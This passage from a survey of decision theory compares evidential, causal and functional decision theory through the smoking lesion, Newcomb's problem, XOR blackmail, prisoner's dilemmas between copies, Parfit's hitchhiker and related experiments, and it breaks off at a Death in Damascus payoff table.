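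V(smoke) = 108,000 + 1,000 = 109,000

V(refrain) = 108,000.

EDT now recommends smoking, by the same $1,000 as CDT.

Philosophers call the craving a tickle. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, explains the name with a Newcomb agent whose little finger tickles exactly when the opaque box is full. Once she has checked for the tickle, her choice gives her no further evidence about the box. The same defence works for Huw Price's example of a chocolate lover who learns that an earlier bodily state causes both migraine and the urge to eat chocolate, and that chocolate itself does not cause migraine. If he can feel the urge, eating the chocolate gives him no further evidence that a migraine is coming, so he may as well eat it.

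Not every common cause produces a feeling that the agent can notice. Ellery Eells argued in the early 1980s that a reflective agent's knowledge of her own beliefs and desires, which he called a metatickle, can always play the same role. He assumed that a common cause can make a rational person choose an act only by giving her beliefs and desires in light of which that act is best, and that the agent believes this about herself. If she then works out what her beliefs and desires are, her choice gives her no further information about the common cause. Her credence in having the lesion is the same given either act, so her evidential expected utilities match the causal ones.

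The screening has to be almost perfect, though. Suppose the lesion also has a slight effect on smoking that bypasses the craving, so that among people with the craving, the lesion is present in 90.1% of those who smoke and 89.9% of those who refrain. The chance of escaping cancer is then about 0.107 given smoking and 0.109 given refraining. The expected payoff of refraining is roughly $960 higher, so under EDT the agent should again give up a harmless pleasure. A habit or a moment of weak will could easily produce this 0.2-percentage-point difference in lesion rates.

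David Lewis granted that the defence works for an agent who knows herself fully, but objected that decision theory should also advise people who lack such knowledge, and that EDT gives them bad advice. This seems right. An agent who cannot tell whether or why she wants to smoke still has to decide, and she has no more influence over the lesion than anyone else does. An evidentialist can reply that she should use the statistics for people like her, but that only restates the original advice.

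### Newcomb's problem and ratifiability

The tickle defence is less convincing in Newcomb's problem. People who take one box and people who take two all want more money, and they can hold the same beliefs about the predictor. They differ in how they get from those beliefs and desires to a choice. An agent who is still deliberating may not know what she will choose, so she cannot work out from her desires what the predictor foresaw. If she does know in advance, like the philosophy graduate student on the quiz show, she is no longer in a true Newcomb problem.

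Jeffrey and Eells wanted EDT to agree with CDT here too. In 1981 Jeffrey argued that an agent acts on the credences and desirabilities she has when she stops deliberating, and that by then her choice gives her no further evidence. Huttegger thinks that he and Eells did not explain carefully enough how deliberation gets her to that point. Suppose she begins with a credence of 0.9 that the opaque box contains the million given that she takes one box, and 0.1 given that she takes both. As she leans towards one box, she grows more confident of the million. But if those two conditional credences stay fixed, taking one box is still worth $900,000 to her and taking both $101,000, and she ends up certain that she will take one box. Brian Skyrms had shown that deliberation of the kind Eells and Jeffrey described does not reliably bring the two theories together. Huttegger drops an assumption that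 all three shared and finds plausible models in which deliberation does bring them together. He still expects the theories to conflict when an agent thinks she might fail to do what she decides.

Evidentialists such as Ahmed want to take one box in Newcomb's problem, so the failure there suits them. They can say that introspection removes the evidence in the lesion case but not in Newcomb's problem. This also gives them a reply to Gibbard and Harper, who argued that anyone who smokes must take both boxes to be consistent.

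Jeffrey tried another way to reach two-boxing in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983). He distinguished making a final decision from carrying it out, since something might intervene between the two. An option is ratifiable if, supposing the agent has finally decided on it, no other option has a higher expected value. Jeffrey proposed that she choose a ratifiable option. Suppose the predictor forecasts her decision with 90% accuracy but cannot foresee a last-moment slip in carrying it out. Her credence that the opaque box is full then depends only on what she has decided.

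| Final decision | Value of taking one box | Value of taking both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| To take one box | $900,000 | $901,000 |
| To take both boxes | $100,000 | $101,000 |

If she has decided on one box, she would do better to take both, so only two-boxing is ratifiable. The agent can get all these numbers from conditional credences, without asking what her act causes.

The result depends on what the predictor can foresee, and Newcomb's problem allows a predictor that also foresees slips. With such a predictor, an agent who decided on one box but took both would probably find the opaque box empty. Taking both would then be worth $101,000 even after a decision to take one, so only one-boxing would be ratifiable.

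Sometimes no option is ratifiable. Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, discuss a version of a problem from Gibbard and Harper in which Death, a perfect predictor, has already chosen the city where he will look for the agent tomorrow. She can stay in Damascus or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo, and her life is worth $1,000 to her. Whichever city she decides on, she expects Death to be there and would do better to choose the other. Plain EDT still recommends staying, because she will die either way and staying saves her the dollar.

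### XOR blackmail

Soares and Levinstein think EDT faces a worse problem than the smoking lesion. An agent hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and very accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how she would respond to a certain letter. The letter asks for $1,000 and explains that the predictor has sent it only because exactly one of these two things is true:

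- The rumour is false, and she will pay.
- The rumour is true, and she will not pay.

The name of the case, XOR blackmail, comes from the logical term for "exactly one of the two". The letter arrives. Should she pay?

We assume for simplicity that the predictor is perfect. If she pays, she learns that the house has no termites, so V(pay) = −1,000. If she refuses, she learns that it has them, so V(refuse) = −1,000,000. EDT therefore recommends paying, by a margin of $999,000. But paying has no effect on whether the house has termites, so according to CDT it only loses her $1,000, whatever her credence that the house has them.

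It helps to compare agents before any letter goes out. Suppose that 1% of such rumours are true.

| | Termites (1%) | No termites (99%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent who would pay | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 | $10,990 |
| An agent who would refuse | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing | $10,000 |

An agent who would pay and one who would refuse are equally likely to have termites. Willingness to pay affects only the circumstances in which the letter arrives, and the agent who would pay loses $990 more on average.

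Soares and Levinstein chose this case partly because they think it is immune to the tickle defence. The lesion story requires an agent who is unsure of her own desires, but the agent in this case can know exactly what she wants and how she feels about blackmail. The correlation comes from the rule for sending letters, so introspection doesn't remove it.

Evidentialists can reply in several ways, each with a drawback. The boldest is to accept the advice to pay. Among people holding this letter, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000, and the agent knows that she is holding it. The average in the table includes agents who would pay and whose houses are infested, but they never get a letter, so they are not in her position. This view is consistent, and someone who takes one box for evidential reasons has little ground for rejecting it. Before any letter arrives, however,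 EDT would advise her to spend up to $990 to bind herself never to pay. It is uncomfortable for a theory to recommend buying protection against its own later advice, though an evidentialist can answer that new evidence often changes what it is rational to do.

Ratifiability can justify refusing to pay. If the predictor forecasts decisions but not slips, an agent who has received the letter and decided to pay can be sure that her house is sound, so she would do better to keep the $1,000. If she has decided to refuse, she can be sure that it is infested, and paying would only add to her loss. Refusing is therefore the only ratifiable option. As in Newcomb's problem, this argument fails if the predictor can also foresee slips.

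She could also adopt the revised theory in *Egan and Agents*. Under this theory, the agent looks for a feature that matters to her and is correlated with her act but causally independent of it, such as the termites. She then holds the feature fixed and asks whether EDT's use of the evidence would mislead her. If so, she assigns that feature the same credence given either act, and refusing is then better by $1,000. But the agent now has to know which features are causally independent of her act, and Jeffrey's theory was attractive because it didn't require that knowledge.

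Soares and Levinstein expect some readers to feel tempted to pay. The case is still a harder problem for EDT than the smoking lesion, because EDT recommends paying even when the agent knows herself perfectly.

### What people do

Both sides in this dispute rely on verdicts they take to be obvious. Psychologists have tested how people choose when an act is a sign of something good but does not cause it.

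Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, had 38 students hold a forearm in circulating cold water, exercise, and then put the arm back in. According to PsyBlog's *Self-Deception In Psychology* (2023), the students thought they were helping with research on athletics. Between the two trials, some were told that people with a long life expectancy tolerate the cold better after exercise, and others were told that such people tolerate it worse. On the second trial, the students' tolerance shifted in the direction they had been told was linked to a long life.

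A self-aware follower of EDT would not do this, although it looks like managing the news. If she knew that she was leaving her arm in the water to get a good result, she would learn nothing about her heart from the extra seconds. Only someone who hides the motive from herself can take them as good news. In a later experiment, reported in *Effort denial in self-deception*, women changed their tolerance of pain when it seemed to be a sign of how good their skin would be in future, but their reports of how hard they had tried suggested the opposite. Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010), in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, propose that people deceive themselves this way by treating a deliberate action as something they merely observed, and that they can do so only when the situation is vague. The tickle defence assumes that agents know their own motives, but the ordinary people in these experiments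 apparently did not.

Quattrone and Tversky's other experiment concerned voting. They gave 315 students one of two theories about which voters decide the margin in an election. Under the first, a student's vote was a sign that her side would win, and she could imagine that by voting she would induce like-minded people to vote too, while under the second her vote was no sign of the result. Her vote had the same causal effect under both theories. More students said they would vote under the first theory, though they only had to say so, not actually vote.

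Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky studied the prisoner's dilemma in *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992). In this game, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. *Explaining interference effects in prisoner dilemma games* (Busemeyer, Asano and Lu, 2025) presents their results alongside those of a 2006 replication.

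| What the player knew | Cooperated in 1992 | Cooperated in 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| The other player had defected | 3% | 9% |
| The other player had cooperated | 16% | 16% |
| Nothing about the other's move | 37% | 34% |

In the 1992 experiment, 25% of participants defected both when they knew the other player had defected and when they knew the other player had cooperated, but cooperated when they did not know the other player's choice. This violates the sure-thing principle, which says that someone who would choose an option if they knew an event had happened, and also if they knew it had not, should choose it when they do not know. Shafir and Tversky concluded that people facing uncertainty often fail to think through each possibility.

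EDT allows a more charitable explanation. A player who knows the other's move gets no evidence about it from her own, but if she doesn't know it, she may take her own cooperation as a sign that someone like her will cooperate too. She could then have a good reason to switch from defecting to cooperating when she doesn't know the other's move, just as an evidentialist takes one box in Newcomb's problem but would take both if she could see inside.

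The idea that players treat their own choices as evidence of what the other player will do does not explain Rachel Croson's 1999 experiments well. Busemeyer and colleagues report that when Croson asked players to predict the other's move before choosing, cooperation fell from 77.5% to 55% in one version of the game and from 62.5% to 42.5% in another. Players who treat their choices as evidence should still do so after being asked for a prediction. The drop is easier to understand if the question made them consider the other player's two possible moves separately, as Shafir and Tversky's account would suggest.

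Shafir and Tversky also gave 40 people a Newcomb problem in which a computer program made the predictions from an existing database, to discourage the thought that the choice could affect the past. Of these people, 65% took one box. Shafir and Tversky attributed this to quasi-magical thinking, in which people act as if they could influence something without really believing that they can.

More recent results make it doubtful that people have a settled intuition. Greene, Latham and colleagues (2024), in *The implicit decision theory of non-philosophers*, gave online participants a game-show version of the problem in which they could take $1,000 or refuse it. In the first of two studies in their preprint, 84.8% of 99 people refused the money, which amounts to taking one box. In the second, 66.3% of 92 people took it. The second version added that the machine gathers its information before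 the show, and its comprehension questions covered cases where the machine is wrong as well as right. Greene and colleagues think these changes, especially the new questions, stopped people from tacitly assuming that their choice affects the money. They may be right, but they also recruited participants for the second study from a different website, and they excluded about 70% of participants from each study, leaving mostly people who had followed the instructions and understood the story.

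If many one-boxers assume some causal influence, they may be following CDT. The philosopher Dilip Ninan has argued that even a small credence in such influence is enough. Suppose the agent gives credence c to the idea that her choice settles what is in the opaque box. One-boxing gains her $999,000 if that is so and loses her $1,000 if it is not, so CDT recommends one-boxing when c is above 0.001. The wording of the standard story does not rule out this explanation, so an evidentialist who cites the popularity of one-boxing has to rule it out on other grounds.

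The same data are a problem for causalists. Greene and colleagues asked participants to imagine waking up with no memory of what they had chosen, and to say which choice they would rather learn they had made. On Joyce's account, a two-boxer should hope to learn that she refused the $1,000, since she would then almost certainly have a million dollars in the bank. But 56 of the 61 two-boxers in the second study preferred to learn that they had taken it. They made the choice that CDT recommends without drawing the distinction between news and efficacy that Joyce uses to justify it.

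## Whether an agent controls what its duplicate does

Some players who cooperated in Shafir and Tversky's experiment may have expected a like-minded partner to cooperate too. As David Lewis argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979), a prisoner's dilemma between players who think alike is a Newcomb problem.

### Two prisoners who think alike

The prisoner's dilemma's likeness to Newcomb's problem is easiest to see when the prizes are the same. Two players sit in separate rooms, and each may take $1,000 or leave it. Each also receives $1,000,000 if the other leaves theirs. The first player's winnings are as follows.

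| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate (leave the $1,000) | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Defect (take the $1,000) | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

These are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, with the other player's choice in place of the prediction. A predictor could forecast what someone will do by building a replica of her and watching it choose. Another person facing the same choice is also a kind of replica, though usually a poor one.

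A poor replica is enough to divide the two theories. Neal supposes that a player's credence in the other's cooperation is p + δ given that she cooperates and p − δ given that she defects. Then

V(cooperate) = 1,000,000(p + δ)

V(defect) = 1,000,000(p − δ) + 1,000,

and EDT recommends cooperating when δ is above 0.0005. Suppose she has already watched 100 similar people play and half of them cooperated. On a standard way of updating, her own choice then gives a δ of about 0.005, ten times what EDT needs. She would have to watch about a thousand players before her own choice became too weak a sign to matter.

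CDT recommends defecting, which pays $1,000 more whatever the other player does. Lewis accepted this advice even for partners who are certain they will decide alike. He called defecting "ratting" because he considered it rational.

Neal also recommends defecting, but he thinks the dilemma differs from Newcomb's problem because nobody has predicted what this particular player will do. Her partner is an equally good replica of anyone else of the same type. Neal compares the dilemma to an "impersonal" Newcomb problem, in which the predictor fills everyone's opaque box if most people in the population would take one box, and otherwise leaves all the opaque boxes empty. Someone who thinks she is typical should treat her own choice as evidence about the majority, so EDT tells her to take one box. But every opaque box has the same contents, so people who take both boxes always leave with $1,000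 more than people who take one.

This is a good argument for taking both boxes when one forecast covers everybody, but it is weaker when each player's partner is a close copy of her. Cooperators then tend to be paired with cooperators, and if the copies are perfect, every cooperator gets a million dollars and every defector gets a thousand.

### Leslie's mirror universe

John Leslie, in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw* (1991), thought that Lewis had seen how alike two agents can be but refused to draw the conclusion. Leslie imagines crossing a plain and reaching what looks like a gigantic mirror. When he pushes his hand against it, he feels flesh. The universe is symmetrical and deterministic, and a double on the far side does whatever he does at the same moment. If he throws a stone and kills a bird, his double kills another.

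Leslie claims that by deciding to throw, he can ensure that his double throws. His double still throws the far stone himself, and if snakes approach them, each man runs because of his own fear. Leslie calls the relation between his decision and his double's throw quasi-causation. It is supposed to be more than evidence, because it gives him reason to be certain that his double will throw and also makes it true that if he threw, his double would.

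Quasi-causation, unlike ordinary causation, is reciprocal, since the double also ensures that Leslie throws. It is compatible with ordinary causes because each man's throw has a full causal history on his own side of the mirror. The throws match because these histories match.

Quasi-causation can also run backward in time. Suppose Newcomb's predictor runs a computer model of the agent faster than the agent lives, so the model takes a simulated thousand before she takes the real one. According to Leslie, her later act quasi-causes the model's earlier act, which then causes, in the ordinary sense, the predictor to leave the opaque box empty. He concludes that taking the thousand would lose her the million, although this is not backward causation, since no influence travels into the past.

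Few real replicas are perfect, so Leslie allows quasi-causation to come in degrees. He compares an unreliable replica with an actor who watches the agent and tries to copy her move. The actor sometimes errs, but his behaviour still depends causally on hers. With these prizes, she should cooperate even if he errs 49% of the time, because cooperating is then worth $510,000 and defecting $491,000. Leslie sees no reason to treat a crude replica with the same error rate differently.

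The actor example also shows why the payoff table alone cannot settle what to do. The game with him has the same table, and defecting pays $1,000 more in each column, yet defecting would be foolish. A causalist agrees, but adds that the actor's move depends causally on the player's, while the replica's does not. Leslie therefore needs his further claim that quasi-causation is "just as good as true causation for guaranteeing that things get done".

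An agent plainly controls what its duplicate does in the sense that it has a method that never fails, but this is too weak a test of control. In a universe whose two sides mirror each other, anyone who wants a bird dead on the far side need only kill one on the near side. But a method can be just as reliable in the case of a lesion that causes smoking, if every smoker has the lesion and no abstainer does. Someone who wants to be free of the lesion can refrain from smoking, and she will always turn out to be free of it. Hardly anyone thinks this gives her a reason to refrain.

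Leslie says that an agent can quasi-cause behaviour that arises from factors like those behind her own, but never the factors themselves. Her smoking could not, even imperfectly, quasi-cause her identical twin to develop a disease associated with a gene for smoking. This gives the usual advice about the smoking lesion, so his view is not simply EDT. But the restriction needs a defence, because in a deterministic universe Leslie's throw guarantees that he was earlier in a state that would lead to throwing, just as surely as it guarantees his double's throw.

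We can better separate the cases by asking what happens when the agent deliberately varies what she does. Leslie tests a computer replica by biting his tongue, waving his arms anticlockwise and darting a hand towards a button while pretending to blow his nose. The replica matches him each time. But if people began to smoke or abstain on a whim, their choices would not match whether they had the lesion. In one of Neal's versions of the story, people randomly assigned to smoke get cancer at the same rate as those assigned not to.

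To test whether one thing causes another, experimenters deliberately vary the first and see whether the link between them survives. The link between duplicates survives only some kinds of variation. If an outsider seized Leslie's arm but not his double's, the two would no longer move together. They would also act differently if each followed the toss of a coin and the coins fell different ways. Leslie's throw is a guide to his double's only while everything that leads to it has a counterpart in the double's situation. With ordinary influence, the bird dies when the stone hits it, whatever led to the throw.

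So quasi-causation is more than a belief the agent holds, because the two mechanisms really are alike and would produce matching behaviour. But Leslie has not shown that the agent controls the other mechanism.

### Means without causes

Gary Drescher begins his 2009 talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* with an account of what a choice is. He imagines a creature in a computer-generated world where one path leads to fruit and another leads off a cliff. The program fixes everything that happens, including which path the creature takes. The creature still does well to work out what would happen on each path and take the better one, and Drescher thinks that human choice is a process of this kind.

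The creature therefore needs to know what would be true if it acted in a certain way. Drescher calls this the "would be-if" relation, and he argues that it extends beyond what an act causes. He defines a predicate P that is true of the universe a billion years ago if and only if the laws of physics lead from its state then to his right hand being up now. If he wants P to have been true, he only has to raise his hand. This neither changes nor causes the past. But he claims to have as much choice about P as about raising his hand, since determinism had already settled both. If he is right, an act can be a means to an end that it does not cause.

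Drescher applies this to a prisoner's dilemma that pays each player $99 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $100 and the other gets nothing. Both players are competent enough to find the correct solution, and both know this. Someone who can add two numbers can do a sum herself to predict what another competent person will get. In the same way, a player can reason that if cooperating is the correct solution, her opponent will cooperate as well. Drescher concludes that each should cooperate for the sake of what the other would then do.

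The comparison with addition assumes part of what is in dispute. If causalists are right, the correct solution is to defect, and a competent opponent will defect. Asking what that opponent would do if a correct solver cooperated is then like asking what another person would write if a sum had a different right answer. Drescher admits that he has no precise theory of the "would be-if" relation, only some results that a good theory should give. He also leaves open how much of the link would remain between players who are not fully rational.

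Joe Carlsmith's *Can you control the past?* (2021) describes a case that doesn't require the players to reason correctly. The agent is a deterministic AI program that wants money only for itself. The authorities copy it, put the copy far away and give both programs exactly the same inputs. Each can send $1,000,000 to the other or take $1,000 for itself. They are too far apart for a signal about one program's choice to reach the other before it chooses, even at the speed of light.

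Each program also has a whiteboard. Whatever one writes, the other writes too, and neither could make the boards differ even for a prize of ten million dollars. Carlsmith says that each in effect controls what the other does, and that defecting would be "totally crazy". If the authorities made the copy on Monday and both programs choose on Friday, Monday's state and the code have already settled the choice. On Friday the agent decides what will always have been true of that state and code, but it doesn't alter them. The copy has the same control over the agent.

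Carlsmith's main complaint about CDT does not depend on describing the agent as controlling its copy's choice. Suppose the agent starts with a credence of 0.01 that its copy will cooperate. Under CDT, cooperating is then worth $10,000 and defecting $11,000. But the agent knows that if it cooperates, it will receive $1,000,000. Carlsmith objects that an agent following CDT chooses based on amounts it should not expect to receive. Someone who thinks the agent only has evidence about the copy's choice, and no control over it, could make the same objection.

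Carlsmith reports that his sense of control is strongest when the copy would match whatever the agent did, for whatever reason, and weaker when the two agree only under particular conditions. But he would still cooperate with a less exact copy if the correlation held when real money was at stake. This suggests that the argument for cooperating depends on the evidence about what the copy will do, and that the sense of control mainly makes the argument vivid.

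### The outcomes that cannot occur

Causalists answer that the copy would have done the same whatever the agent did. On their view, when both programs defect, if one had cooperated instead, the other would still have defected and the cooperator would have got nothing.

Carlsmith replies that one program cannot cooperate while the other defects, because the programs are identical and have identical inputs. Two of the four cells in the payoff table therefore contradict the description of the case. Each column contains one of them, so both comparisons in the dominance argument include an impossible outcome.

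This reasoning also removes one of the two outcomes that Carlsmith wants to keep. If the program will defect on these inputs, its code rules out mutual cooperation just as it rules out a split. Removing every outcome that the facts exclude leaves only one, so there is nothing to choose between. A defender of cooperation therefore has to explain why both matching outcomes count as open.

The obvious explanation is that both options are possible for all the agent knows. This makes sense of deliberation, but it leads back to weighing options by evidence. FDT says instead that the agent should ask what would follow if the code gave a different output everywhere it runs. Causalists prefer to hold the copy's choice fixed and suppose that only the agent's own choice is different, even if that means supposing that the program deviates slightly from how it works. Calling something "impossible" doesn't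 settle which of these suppositions should guide a choice.

The causalist's case for defecting rests entirely on the positions of the lone cooperator and the lone defector, and the agent is certain beforehand that it will never be in either. This is a problem for the causalist even if, as she can say, her comparisons are meant to rank the options and not to forecast the winnings. She also can't use the reply two-boxers often give to Newcomb's problem, that the predictor has rigged the game by rewarding irrational people, because nobody has rigged the game between the twins. Leslie quotes Lewis's view that defecting is rational "no matter how much alike the two partners may be", and calls the conclusion deplorable.

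### Letting the decision cause the prediction

Some philosophers, including Wolfgang Spohn, hope to avoid this drawback by finding an ordinary causal route from the choice to the prediction. As Neal describes Spohn's view, an agent has in effect decided between one box and two before the predictor examines her, even if she has never thought about the question, and her later deliberation only reveals a view she already held.

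If so, the decision, or the disposition behind it, can help cause the prediction. CDT then gives the two decisions the same values as EDT does, and causalists could take one box without giving up the principle that only influence counts.

Neal objects that people can reconsider a view and reach a quite different conclusion. In a Newcomb problem, the agent has plenty of time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes, and any change of mind then comes too late to influence the prediction. If she can no longer change her mind, it is hard to see what she is still choosing. Spohn's proposal may correctly identify which disposition is beneficial, but a causalist facing the boxes can still ask why she should act on it.

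The proposal might also cover Carlsmith's programs, since a disposition present before the copying would help cause both choices. It does not cover Leslie's double, because neither man was copied from the other, so no earlier decision by one shaped what the other does.

### Predictors that use statistics

Neal looks for the causal route in how the predictor works. He thinks a moderately good predictor needs no future technology. It could sort people by traits such as birthplace, height, brain volume and whether they have studied philosophy. It would learn how each group tends to choose by staging trial runs with faked evidence of its accuracy.

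For example, suppose that 80% of people belong to a group in which 5% take one box, and the other 20% to a group in which 55% do. The predictor forecasts one-boxing for everyone in the smaller group and for a random 13.9% of the larger group. Its forecasts are then right for about 77% of one-boxers and about 77% of two-boxers. For a participant who doesn't know her group or its habits, and has no other reason to think herself unusual, the expected value under EDT is about $770,000 for one-boxing and $231,000 for two-boxing.

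Neal would take both boxes. He imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in religion, books and food. Some of these differences affect how people choose, and the predictor uses them to make its forecasts. He argues that if a participant knew exactly which influences linked her choice to the forecast, she would see that she should take both boxes. Since this holds whatever the influences are, he says, she should also take both when she doesn't know them.

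Ahmed, whom Neal quotes, rejects this kind of step. The agent's choice is evidence of what is in the box only until she learns about the influences, so an evidentialist can reasonably choose differently before and after learning about them. Neal's argument therefore assumes the point at issue.

Neal has a better argument in a new version of the smoking lesion, where everyone wants to smoke and knows that smoking is harmless. The lesion affects only which decision rule people follow, and those who have it tend to reason like causalists and smoke. Because everyone has the craving, the tickle defence fails, and EDT seems to imply that an agent should not smoke. Neal thinks she should smoke anyway. Since a statistical predictor relies on much the same kind of common cause, anyone who shares his judgement about this lesion has a strong reason to take both boxes. Evidentialists may not share it,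 because the case is much stranger than the original.

Leslie would take one box even if the predictor were right only 60% of the time. He holds that the agent's choice imperfectly quasi-causes the choices of people like her, and that the predictor's statistics could include those people.

### The chooser as a simulation

Neal argues that a predictor who is right 99.99% of the time, unlike a less accurate one, would have to simulate the participant's thoughts and surroundings in detail. Her choice may depend on whether a memory happens to come back to her or her pencil breaks during a calculation. He says such a simulation may never be possible, but if it were, it would be conscious and have the same experiences as the participant. Someone facing the boxes could not tell whether she was the real participant or the simulation the predictor had run to decide how to fill them.

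If she is real, she takes what is in the boxes she chooses, but if she is the simulation, her choice determines whether the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box. The table gives the real participant's winnings.

| | She is real, and the simulation takes one box | She is real, and the simulation takes both | She is the simulation, and the real participant takes one box | She is the simulation, and the real participant takes both |
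|---|---|---|---|---|
| She takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |

One-boxing costs $1,000 in the first two columns and gains $1,000,000 in the last two. If she has a credence of 0.5 in being the simulation,

U(one box) − U(both boxes) = 0.5 × (−1,000) + 0.5 × 1,000,000 = 499,500.

So CDT recommends taking one box, without counting her choice as evidence of the other's. The odds need not be even, since CDT recommends this whenever her credence in being the simulation is above about 0.001.

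The calculation depends on a view about consciousness. Neal assumes functionalism, the view that whether a system has a mind depends on how it works, not on what it is made of. If an unconscious program could predict just as well, an agent who knew she was conscious would know she was real. Neal says CDT should then recommend taking both boxes, as it does with a statistical predictor. The best choice would therefore depend on whether the predictor's program is conscious, even though its forecasts would be equally accurate either way. People drawn to taking one box because the predictor is hardly ever wrong are probably not relying on any such view about consciousness.

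The calculation also assumes that the simulation cares about the real participant's money. Neal thinks it would be bizarre for her not to care about someone so like her, especially when she may be that person. Carlsmith objects that a selfish agent makes perfect sense. If she is the simulation, the predictor will shut her down whatever she does, and she may not care what anyone else wins. Suppose she is 99% confident that both versions of her will take both boxes. One-boxing is then worth half of $10,000 to her and two-boxing half of $11,000, so CDT still recommends taking both.

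Neal also considers a predictor that runs three simulations and follows the majority. The agent's best strategy is to randomise, taking one box with a probability of about 0.9998. This improves her expected winnings by only eight cents, but Neal uses the case to argue that the real and simulated participants are not a single person who must always make the same choice. However, they all use the same probability, so the case still depends on a close match between them.

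Doubt about which twin she is gives a selfish agent no causal reason to cooperate. Whichever one she is, cooperating sends the million to the other twin, and defecting earns her $1,000. Carlsmith adds that he would cooperate even if the twins knew which of them was which, because one had a blue hat and the other a red one, as long as their choices were still correlated closely enough.

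## Logical dependence and functional decision theory

Carlsmith's two programs make the same choice because they run the same code on the same inputs. Functional decision theory (FDT) bases a rule for choosing on this fact. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, developed FDT from Yudkowsky's "timeless" decision theory and Wei Dai's "updateless" decision theory. It is named after the decision function, which takes an agent's beliefs and goals as inputs and outputs an act.

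### Two calculators

Suppose a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both compute 6288 + 1048, so they must give the same answer. Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, their behaviour "subjunctively depends" on that function.

Two calculators agree on a sum because both work properly and the sum has only one answer. Any two calculators on Earth share some history, which could be a common cause of the match. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore also imagine that humans and aliens discovered arithmetic independently and built calculators on opposite sides of the universe. These calculators would still agree, though they have no shared history to explain it.

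Subjunctive dependence also includes ordinary causal dependence. If a scribe in Paris copies down whatever the calculator shows, she would have written something else if it had shown a different result. But suppose both calculators happen to be pink. If the scribe had bought a green one, the one in Tokyo would still have been pink. The match in colour is a coincidence, so it does not count as subjunctive dependence in FDT.

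FDT counts more kinds of dependence as influence than CDT does, but fewer than EDT does. A predictor who works out what the agent's function will output is like the second of two calculators doing the same sum, because the prediction matches the agent's choice without being caused by it.

### Setting the output of the function

Yudkowsky and Soares state both their own rule and CDT's in terms of interventions on a graph:

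CDT: choose the a that maximises E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)

FDT: choose the a that maximises E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

Here V is the value of the outcome, E is its expected value, x is what the agent has observed, P is her credences and G is her graph. In CDT, the operator "do" marks an intervention on the act, and in FDT it marks an intervention on the function's output for the inputs P, G and x.

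FDT's graph needs nodes for mathematical facts as well as physical ones, and its arrows stand for logical as well as causal dependence. One node represents the output of the agent's own function. She can include it before she knows its value, just as she can write "6288 + 1048" before doing the sum.

In Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the procedure goes as follows.

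1. Draw arrows from the function's output to the agent's act and to the prediction. Draw another from the prediction to the opaque box, and arrows from the act and the box to her winnings.
2. Set the output to "one box". The act follows, and so, with probability 0.99, does the prediction. The opaque box is then full with probability 0.99.
3. Set the output to "both boxes". Now the box is full with probability 0.01.
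4. Choose the output with the higher expected winnings.

CDT's graph has no arrow from the act to the prediction, so intervening on the act does not change the probability, p, that the box is full.

| | Chance of a full box if she sets "one box" | Chance of a full box if she sets "both boxes" | Value of one box | Value of both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | p | p | 1,000,000p | 1,000,000p + 1,000 |
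| FDT | 0.99 | 0.01 | $990,000 | $11,000 |

Soares and Levinstein put the difference in a slogan: "Intervene on the algorithm, not on the action."

Someone might object that an FDT agent who sees that she will take one box should be 99% sure that this box is full, and should then take the other box as well. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that she can consider taking both only by supposing that her function outputs "both boxes". Under that supposition, the predictor probably foresaw this output and left the first box empty.

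FDT assigns the same values as EDT here. The two theories differ in the smoking lesion problem, where the graph has an arrow from the function to smoking but none from the function to the lesion or to cancer. Setting the output to "smoke" doesn't change the probability of cancer, so an FDT agent smokes.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

FDT differs from both older theories in a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she will pay $1,000 from a cash machine when they arrive. The driver cannot enforce the deal but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. For the agent, being left to die would be as bad as losing $1,000,000.

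Once she is in the city, CDT recommends not paying, because paying only makes her poorer. EDT recommends the same, because she already knows that she is safe. If she follows either theory and can foresee this, she can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave her in the desert.

In FDT's graph, the output for the input "I have reached the city" settles whether she pays there. It also settles whether her promise is sincere, because in the desert she has to work out what she would do in the city. The expected losses are

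pay: 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,990

refuse: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000.

So under FDT she should pay, even after she has arrived and knows she is safe. She uses that observation only to identify which output to set, whereas a follower of CDT or EDT would use it to rule out the possibility that the driver left her behind.

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker. The predictor puts in the million only if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. Under FDT, the agent should leave it. Many people would pay the driver but take both transparent boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the framing explains the difference, and they mention that a hitchhiker who didn't pay would be betraying someone who saved her life. That moral reason is enough to explain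 why people would pay, so the popularity of paying gives FDT little support. The transparent boxes are a better test, and most people reject FDT's recommendation in that case.

### Death in Damascus

Soares and Levinstein also argue against CDT using the case of Death, a perfect predictor who has already chosen the city where he will wait for the agent.

| | Death is in Damascus | Death is in Aleppo |
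|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | $0 | $1,000 |
| Flee to Aleppo | $999 | −$1 |

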